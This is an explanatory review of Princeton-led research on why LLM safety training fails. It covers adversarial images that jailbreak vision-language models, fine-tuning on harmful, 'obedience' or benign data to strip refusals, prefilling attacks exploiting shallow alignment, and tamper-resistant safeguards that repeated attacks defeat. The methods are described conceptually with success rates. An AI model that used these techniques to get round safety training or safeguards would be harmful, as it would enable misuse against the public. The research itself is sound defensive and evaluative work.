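# Princeton research on language model safety, jailbreaking and fine-tuning

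## What is safety training, and how can an altered image defeat it?

Safety training, also called safety alignment, is the part of a language model's training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers at Princeton University and colleagues elsewhere have studied how and why it fails, and what engineering and law can do about it. They have defeated it with altered images and small amounts of further training, and have tested safeguards that others proposed for models anyone can download. Most of their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so some of the findings may no longer hold.

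Prateek Mittal, Peter Henderson and Xiangyu Qi recur throughout this research. Mittal works on computer security, and Henderson works on computer science and law. Henderson was at Stanford when the group's two 2023 papers appeared and is now, according to Princeton Engineering's page *Peter Henderson*, an assistant professor of computer science and of public and international affairs. Qi, first author on both papers, was Mittal's doctoral student and later Henderson's as well. MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors, lists him as a researcher at OpenAI, where he works on making language models robust. OpenAI, one of whose models the group attacked, had earlier helped fund his doctoral research, according to *Xiangyu Qi*, a profile by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. The outside partners on the early work were Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia at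 Virginia Tech and Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Illinois and Chicago joined for a later benchmark.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of web text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model becomes fluent and learns a great deal, but it gains no particular tendency to refuse requests.

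Developers add refusals afterwards, mostly by two methods. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of requests and good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Both methods are forms of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Customers also fine-tune finished models for particular jobs, and the group found in its second 2023 paper that this can remove the refusals.

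A jailbreak is any method that gets a safety-trained model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The word comes from phone jailbreaking, in which owners exploit software flaws to install programs the maker forbids. In early 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, using role-play scenarios or prompts that made the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless.

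### Measuring refusals

Testing a model's refusals requires a list of requests it should refuse and a way to judge whether it did. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew 11 categories of prohibited use from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, including malware, fraud, privacy violations and tailored financial advice, and collected 30 requests for each. The resulting set of 330 requests is called HEx-PHI. It omits legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, all of which OpenAI's policy restricted, because OpenAI's models answered most such requests anyway. HEx-PHI therefore measures whether a model keeps the refusals its developers gave it, but is a poor measure of whether its behaviour matches the whole policy.

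GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scores each answer from 1 to 5. It receives the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and writes out its reasoning before giving the score. An answer scores 1 if it declines or steers towards something permitted, and 5 if it fulfils the request completely. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers score 5.

The paper shows why simpler methods of judging answers were not good enough. One common method counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrases. When the group requested a scientific-looking article tying vaccines to autism, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one that found no link, and the method counted this as a successful attack. Another answer explained how to smuggle contraband but was counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". Toxicity filters missed far more. OpenAI's moderation tool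 flagged about a tenth of the answers from a model whose safety training the group had deliberately removed, while GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score to about nine in ten.

Four of the authors checked the judge against their own ratings of 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. The harmfulness rate depends on the distinction between scores of 4 and 5, where agreement is probably closer to the lower figure. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, though a jump from near zero to 90% is clearly meaningful.

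Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* to correct three faults in earlier safety tests, and some of their criticism applies to HEx-PHI. Categories such as "illegal activity" were too broad, grouping quite different offences together. Coverage was also uneven, with requests about self-harm less than a third as common as requests about fraud across ten older datasets. SORRY-Bench has 44 narrow topics with ten requests each, so a company that allows its model to give legal advice can ignore that topic. Older tests also paid little attention to wording, although phrasing a request as a question, misspelling it or translating it into Tamil can change whether a model refuses. Xie and colleagues reworded every request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 more.

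The remaining fault was the cost of using a model like GPT-4 as the judge. The team trained a small judge model on more than 7,000 human verdicts. It agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as well as the large models, and could grade a full run in about ten seconds. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer contains substantial help, regardless of any disclaimers. Among more than 50 models, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 refused most, and Mistral's models complied far more often. Almost all the models refused to help with harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. This suggests that refusals depend a good deal on company policy, which a single safety score doesn't show.

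### The 2023 image attack

The group's first jailbreak predates both tests and targeted vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An encoder converts the image into the same kind of internal numbers that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the two together. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that image inputs would be harder to defend than text inputs.

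Their reason was that small, calculated changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, a problem computer vision researchers had known about for a decade without finding a dependable defence. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered by optimisation to make a model misbehave. An attack on a classifier can only produce a wrong label, but a language model can write almost anything, so an attacker can try to do much more damage.

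The attack itself is simple. The researchers gathered 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then searched for the image *x* that made those sentences as probable as possible as the model's output, which means minimising

−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*),

where *yᵢ* runs over the 66 sentences. At each step they computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a small change would raise the probability, and nudged the image that way. The calculation requires the model's weights. Some images began as a photograph of a panda and had to stay close to it; others began as random noise and could become anything.

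This procedure involves no requests or refusals. Yet when the researchers placed a finished image before ordinary harmful requests, the model complied with many that were unrelated to the 66 sentences, including requests for help with violent crime. Qi and colleagues explain this by comparison with prompt tuning, in which engineers optimise a model's input instead of its weights and get results close to those of fine-tuning. On this view, the image acts as a tuned prompt, and the model generalises from the 66 sentences, which are examples of how an unsafe model writes, as it would from any other examples. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

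This kind of search works better on pixels than on words. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in tiny steps, whereas words are discrete, so an attacker has to try substitutions. There are also far more images to search than word sequences. In MiniGPT-4, the open-weight model at the centre of the study, one image takes up the space of 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues count about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, against at most 10^128 sequences of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

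To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful when the model received an ordinary image, an image altered with no limit on pixel changes, or optimised text in place of an image.

| Category | Ordinary image | Altered image | Optimised text |
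|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 produced harmful answers to between 20% and 50% of the requests even with no attack. Its language component, Vicuna, had weak safety training because it had learned to refuse only by imitating conversations with ChatGPT. The version of LLaVA that the group used is a better test because it was built on Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with extensive human-feedback training. For LLaVA, the researchers measured toxicity rather than compliance. They gave the model 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations and ran an automatic classifier on the output. Stronger safety training lowered the starting point, but the attack still raised the toxic share from 9.2%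 to 52.3%.

The text version took roughly 12 times as much computation and still did worse in every category. On violence and crime, it left the model less compliant than before. Qi and colleagues did not generalise from this result, since better methods of searching over text might close the gap. Their caution was justified shortly after their first version appeared, when Andy Zou and colleagues published optimised text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard without having the weights of any of them.

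The weights of most commercial models are secret, so an attacker would have to prepare the image on some other model. The group tested whether images made for one model also worked on others, using MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5%, but LLaVA's only from 9.2% to 17.9%. The larger increase was between similar models, since MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both contain Vicuna. For each pair of models, the published figure is also the best result from several images.

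The researchers tested one defence, which adds random noise to an incoming image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the image without the noise. For images with no limit on pixel changes, this cut the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that were toxic from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary image. It worked less well on the most subtly altered images, where the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise. The paper calls the defence effective at every noise level, which overstates the results for these subtler images. An attacker who knows about the defence might also plan around it, and one who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out.

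Qi and colleagues called their evaluation a proof of concept. Some advisers to legislators wanted the European Union's AI Act to promote human-feedback training as a standard method. Qi and colleagues argued that legislators should leave room for methods to change, because training on text does not automatically protect a model against images. OpenAI cited the study in the safety report for its first GPT-4 model with vision, according to Qi's own web page.

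### Altered images and newer models

The 2023 recipe no longer works well. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to make an image on Qwen2-VL, a newer open-weight model, and tested the image on five others. On one standard set of harmful requests, the five complied 5.6% of the time with the image and 6.0% without it. On three small commercial models, the image lowered compliance from 20.0% to 11.5%. It also lowered compliance on Qwen2-VL, where it should have worked best. That last result is odd and calls for some caution, since Cui and colleagues ran the old recipe as a comparison for their own method and had little reason to tune it.

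Their own method shows that the weakness remains. On Qwen2-VL, with access to the model's weights, it raised compliance with the same requests from 0.4% to 72.7%. On the three commercial models, in tests that left out the most dangerous requests, it raised average compliance from 20.0% to 32.3%. Part of the gain comes from rewording the request that accompanies the image.

Attackers have struggled to make altered images work across models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 models in which images that worked on one model mostly failed on others, with partial success only between close variants of the same model. This conflicts less with the 2023 figures than it first appears to, because two of those three models were closely related. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation. Text is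 the native input of every language model, while an altered image in effect disturbs one particular model's internal activations, and a disturbance fitted to one model may not work on another. Optimised text did transfer among the 16 vision-language models in that study.

Models also differ widely in how easily altered pixels mislead them. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture, a different aim from jailbreaking. When the changes to the picture were large, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite Vision, a small open model. On Phi-3.5 Vision, another small open model, it succeeded about 2% of the time regardless of the size of the changes.

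Attackers of recent commercial models have largely switched from calculated noise to pictures that carry a harmful meaning alongside innocent-looking text. These attacks don't require access to the model's weights. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four such attacks on six models, usually allowing up to five attempts per request. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant, with attack success rates between 8% and 14%. Rates ranged from 4% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6% to 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 33% to 98% for Gemini 3 Flash.

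Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not carry over reliably to images, much as Qi and colleagues had warned. Their results support this for some attacks and some models. The most successful attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked 40.9% of the time with images and 10.7% in an equivalent text form. But another of the four attacks worked better as text on every model where they tried both forms, so images are no longer always the easier way to attack a model. Some attacks failed only because the model misunderstood the picture, and better vision could make those attacks succeed.

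The most useful defence in the study was a small classifier that read only the model's answers. It caught most of the harmful answers produced by the attack it was tested on, and rarely flagged a refusal. A company can use such a classifier to filter answers before customers see them, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the filter and can also fine-tune it.

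## Does safety training survive fine-tuning?

Safety training often does not survive fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two well-known models on ten examples each and removed at least half of their refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also removed some refusals.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo secret but sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains a copy of the model on them for the customer to use. Meta lets anyone download Llama 2, so the researchers fine-tuned it themselves, following Meta's official procedure.

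Each training example has a system prompt *s* (the developer's standing instructions), a user's request *u* and the answer *a* that the model should learn to give. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δ*θ* to the weights *θ* that makes those answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; *θ* + Δ*θ*),

where *i* runs over the examples. The image attack used nearly the same expression, but there the researchers altered the input and left the weights alone. No term in the formula penalises the loss of refusals. They survive only if the changes that fit the new examples happen to leave them intact.

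### Three levels of risk

The paper describes three levels of risk, each harder to spot in the training data than the one before. The table gives the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI, in percent, before and after fine-tuning. Starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
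| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

At the first level, the examples are openly harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Training on ten of them through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and on Llama 2 the attack took five updates to the weights. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalised from a few examples to many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI and Meta had used thousands of examples or more to train the models to refuse. Qi and colleagues took this imbalance as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially, and they went on to test the idea.

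The second level is meant to get past a company's screening of training data. The researchers wrote ten harmless conversations that gave the model a new identity whose first priority was obedience. The original models often refused when given this identity only as an instruction, but training on it removed most of the refusals. The table shows the highest rate from several lengths of training. Length mattered a good deal for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate was only 7.3% after one of the shorter runs.

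At the third level, nobody intends any harm. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. Training on either one for a single pass made both models noticeably less safe. So did training on a dataset that developers use to turn a language model into a vision-language model, which raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0% to 18.8%. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage, so a careless customer could get worse results.

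Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning weakens safety training. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca and Dolly pair requests with helpful answers, so training on them may make a model more compliant in general. The experiments do not separate the two causes. The damage was also uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. The original safety data may have included few examples on these topics, though the pretraining text could also be responsible.

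Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how realistic, practical or serious the resulting harm would be. Tailored financial advice and help with malware count equally toward the harmfulness rate. They found that the fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks, so the harmful answers were not gibberish.

### Remedies tested in 2023

OpenAI already screened customers' training data, but its filter let all 100 harmful examples through. The company's public moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and the best of the other standard filters flagged 27. GPT-4, given the judging instructions from HEx-PHI, flagged all 100, so screening could have been much better at the time. No filter, including GPT-4, flagged the obedience data.

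The researchers also mixed safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the obedience data, ten safety examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. Safety examples helped least with Alpaca, the case that matters most to honest customers. Adding 500 lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. Qi and colleagues point out that the model's original refusals came from human-feedback training, which fine-tuning on a few example refusals may not replace.

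A company can also test a model after fine-tuning and withhold it if it fails. But the group showed that a dishonest customer can train a model to pass such a test and still give harmful answers once in use.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

The 2023 paper warned that attackers might search for benign data that is unusually damaging. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found many such examples in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They ranked every example in the two datasets by its similarity to a few harmful requests and answers.

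They measured similarity both by comparing the model's internal state at the end of each example and by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each example would push the weights. If a cake recipe and a harmful answer have gradients that point the same way, a small step of training on the recipe also makes the harmful answer more probable. The dot product of the two gradients estimates the size of this increase.

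Similarity to harmful answers was a poor predictor by itself of which examples would damage safety. When similarity was measured with gradients, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-ranked. He and colleagues fixed this by subtracting each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests from its score. Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled 66.5% of harmful requests after training on the new top 100, compared with 3.8% after training on the new bottom 100.

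The next table compares their selections with other training data. It shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the same Llama 2 model fulfilled after fine-tuning on each, as judged by GPT-3.5. Before fine-tuning, the model fulfilled none.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 selected by internal state | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
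| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, slightly less than the best Alpaca selection. The difference depends on how answers are judged, since simply counting those without refusal phrases gave about 95% for both. A filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove in the Alpaca selection. The examples selected by internal state also raised the rate more than random ones did on other models, to 57.0% against 25.9% on Llama 3 and to 49.3% against 34.2% on Google's Gemma.

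Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or sums. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in their 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, and the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 arithmetic and unit-conversion questions from Alpaca gave 56.3%. Even a random sample from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, gave 41.0%, which is a problem for anyone fine-tuning a model to do maths.

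Luxi He and colleagues offer only conjectures about the cause. The gradients of lists and maths problems have a very slight positive similarity to those of harmful answers, while those of random examples have a slight negative similarity. Training on lists may also teach the model to begin its answer with "1." instead of an apology.

The ranking can also pick out safer data. Training on the GSM8K problems with the lowest gradient ranking produced a rate of 19.4%, less than half that of a random sample. He and colleagues describe the gain in maths ability as similar, but accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the random sample. Both gains are small enough that the difference could be noise. It is unclear from this test whether customers can avoid the damage without losing the benefit of fine-tuning.

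### Safeguards built into the weights

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data and test the resulting model. Once it releases the weights, it can do neither, so any protection has to be built into the weights. Much of the work on such protection concerns biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

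Tamper-resistant safeguards are designed to keep working after an attacker has trained the model further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, one of the best known. TAR first scrambles the model's internal representations of a restricted subject. Then, at each step, the developers simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how much restricted knowledge the attacked copy recovers, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. A second part of the objective penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text. Henderson worked on a similar approach for smaller language models before joining Princeton.

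Tamirisa and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, an unprotected Llama 3 model scored 70.5%, and TAR reduced this to 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the average was 35.2%, while scores under four rival methods all rose back above 61%. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

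In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and a related defence, RepNoise, which pushes the model's representations of harmful material towards random noise. They attacked the models the defences' developers had released, using the kinds of attack each defence was supposed to withstand.

Repeating the attacks broke both defences. The RepNoise team's code had presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the researchers shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. In two settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each, and the most successful run of each attack pushed the biology score above 60%. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the defenders had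 reported them accurately but had run the attacks too few times.

Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks worked more reliably with widely used training software than with the defenders' own code. Part of TAR's protection seems to have come from instability at the very start of an attacker's training, which an attacker can avoid. The first TAR model scored at chance in the test's usual format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

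The TAR team released a second version that no longer had this last weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It was also worse at refusing other harmful requests, with a harmfulness rate of 18.8% on HEx-PHI, up from 4.3%. The defence against one kind of misuse had weakened the model's general safety training, much as fine-tuning on Alpaca had in 2023.

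Both defences aimed to remove harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if the knowledge were gone, training on unrelated material could not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples, either the obedience data or the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected, largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful requests. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on text that its developers had chosen to let the model keep. The knowledge had probably never been removed, which makes "unlearning" a misleading name for these methods.

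According to the study, researchers should state exactly which attacks a defence covers, just as a safe's rating certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Within those limits, they should design attacks around the particular defence, repeat them, check for damage to a wide range of ordinary abilities, and report the worst result as well as the average. In the version the group examined, for example, TAR's headline figure was an average over 28 attacks. Only two of them used a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and defeats TAR, so TAR's failure against it barely affected the average.

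The version of the TAR paper that the group examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the revised version claims resistance to only hundreds. It also acknowledges the lost accuracy and the weakness against some kinds of fine-tuning, and argues that developers can patch such gaps one by one. Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and accept that imperfect defences may make attacks harder or prevent accidental damage. Such defences are useful against casual misuse but much less so against a determined attacker, who needs to succeed only once and can then share the altered weights with everyone else.

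### Keeping knowledge out of the model

If safeguards added late only hide knowledge, developers could try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. Their strongest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

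The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The safeguards added after pretraining that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison withstood less than a tenth as much. Unrelated fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats either, a test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, calling it compute-intensive and delicate.

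This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive serious fine-tuning, but it has important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The fine-tuning attack was also narrower than those in the durability study, with four runs at largely the same settings, though O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others can test them more thoroughly. Filtering is also better suited to specialised knowledge than to harassment or fraud, which require little beyond what a useful model already knows.

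OpenAI got less encouraging results with a much larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests before the release of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related pretraining datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction. This is compatible with the earlier result, because halving the data still leaves a model with plenty to learn from, and gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways.

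Wallace and colleagues also assumed that the refusals would not last. With further training, they brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and used the altered model to judge the risk of releasing gpt-oss. The altered model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This test is more realistic than counting refusals, because anyone can retrain the model. But the comparison with existing open-weight models becomes easier to pass each time someone releases another capable one.

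### Where matters stand in 2026

Nobody has yet shown a way to make refusals in an open-weight model survive a determined attacker. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that people with the weights can bypass both TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. SEAM, a newer defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, generally held up worse than TAR. Kuo and colleagues propose a useful addition to both defences, but it lowers the success of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

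Commercial services have more options because they control the training. They can screen data, add safety examples, test the finished model and filter its answers. The group gave OpenAI its results before publishing in 2023, and OpenAI may have strengthened its service since, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could do through a commercial service now. Screening is still difficult in principle because the most damaging data can look harmless.

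Developers still unintentionally weaken a model's refusals when they fine-tune it on medical, legal or programming data, according to Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing the damage. Most teams have tested their method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and their own choice of competing methods, so developers cannot easily tell which one to use. Seth and colleagues have released software that runs the methods under the same tests.

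## Why is safety training so easy to undo?

Safety training is easy to undo partly because, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), it mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer to a harmful request. They call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, according to Princeton Engineering's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

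### Evidence from the opening tokens

Safety-trained models usually start their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues prefilled answers from the base versions of both models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of an answer and letting the model continue from there. The table gives the harmfulness rate, in percent, for each opening.

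| Prefilled opening | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into help halfway through, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making the model likely to begin with a refusal.

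To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version along the same harmful answers. At every token they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)].

Here *v* runs over all possible next tokens, *p* is the safety-trained model's probability for each and *q* is the base model's. *D* is zero where the two models agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, *D* was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer has started, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

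KL divergence counts every kind of difference, including style. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked at which tokens a base model still preferred more strongly than its safety-trained version did, and found that most were punctuation, formatting and common words (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*). The prefilling experiments are therefore more direct evidence about safety than KL divergence is.

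A simple case shows why shallow training can pass ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h₁* | *x*) × *p*(rest | *x*, *h₁*).

If training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, so the model never gives this answer on its own. But if someone supplies the first token, the model always completes the answer.

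Standard training methods do little to prevent this. In instruction tuning, people write examples that refuse from the first word, and nobody writes an answer that starts helping with a crime and then stops. Human-feedback training rewards the model for answers it has written itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has nothing to penalise later in the answer.

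### How known jailbreaks get past the opening

Prefilling a model's response with tokens from a harmful answer is itself a jailbreak. Five such tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 42.1% of HEx-PHI requests, and 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. In 2024 Anthropic also offered prefilling to customers to steer its Claude models.

Shallow alignment also explains why some attacks work even though they don't alter the answer directly. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published optimised text strings, found by searching for text that makes the model likely to begin its answer agreeably. The search ignores the rest of the answer, which works if the rest follows from the opening. Another attack samples many answers under different randomness settings. By chance, some don't begin with the usual refusal, and the model continues from there.

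Fine-tuning attacks fit the same pattern. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions shifted most over the first few tokens. The safety-trained model had given the first tokens of the harmful answers very low probability, so those positions had the largest errors and gradients. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

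Harmless data may weaken safety training in a similar way. A chat model tends to open with pleasantries, but many datasets go straight to the answer, which again produces large gradients at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disturb the refusal openings. When they fine-tuned the model to summarise conversations, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

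Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) added in the published version that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability. They acknowledged that earlier attackers had exploited the effect. Their contribution was to connect these attacks and use that connection to design fixes.

### Training a model to recover

The first repair trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. In half of the training examples, the refusal came directly after the request. In the other half, the text began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched abruptly to the refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included everyday requests paired with its original answers.

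The next table shows attack success rates, in percent. AdvBench is another set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The repair made the model only slightly less helpful in general. The repaired model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions, down from 51.8% before the repair. But optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still produced an attack success rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The repair was much better at preventing accidental damage, reducing the rate after fine-tuning on conversation summaries from 23.4% to 2.1%. Meta had not released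 Llama 2's safety data, so the researchers could only add their examples to a finished model. Including such examples from the start might work better.

Later tests found that the protection weakens deeper into an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a version of Gemma 2 trained to recover in this way and prefilled its answers with 500 harmful tokens. It refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while ordinary Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3%. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some answers that became harmless without an explicit refusal.

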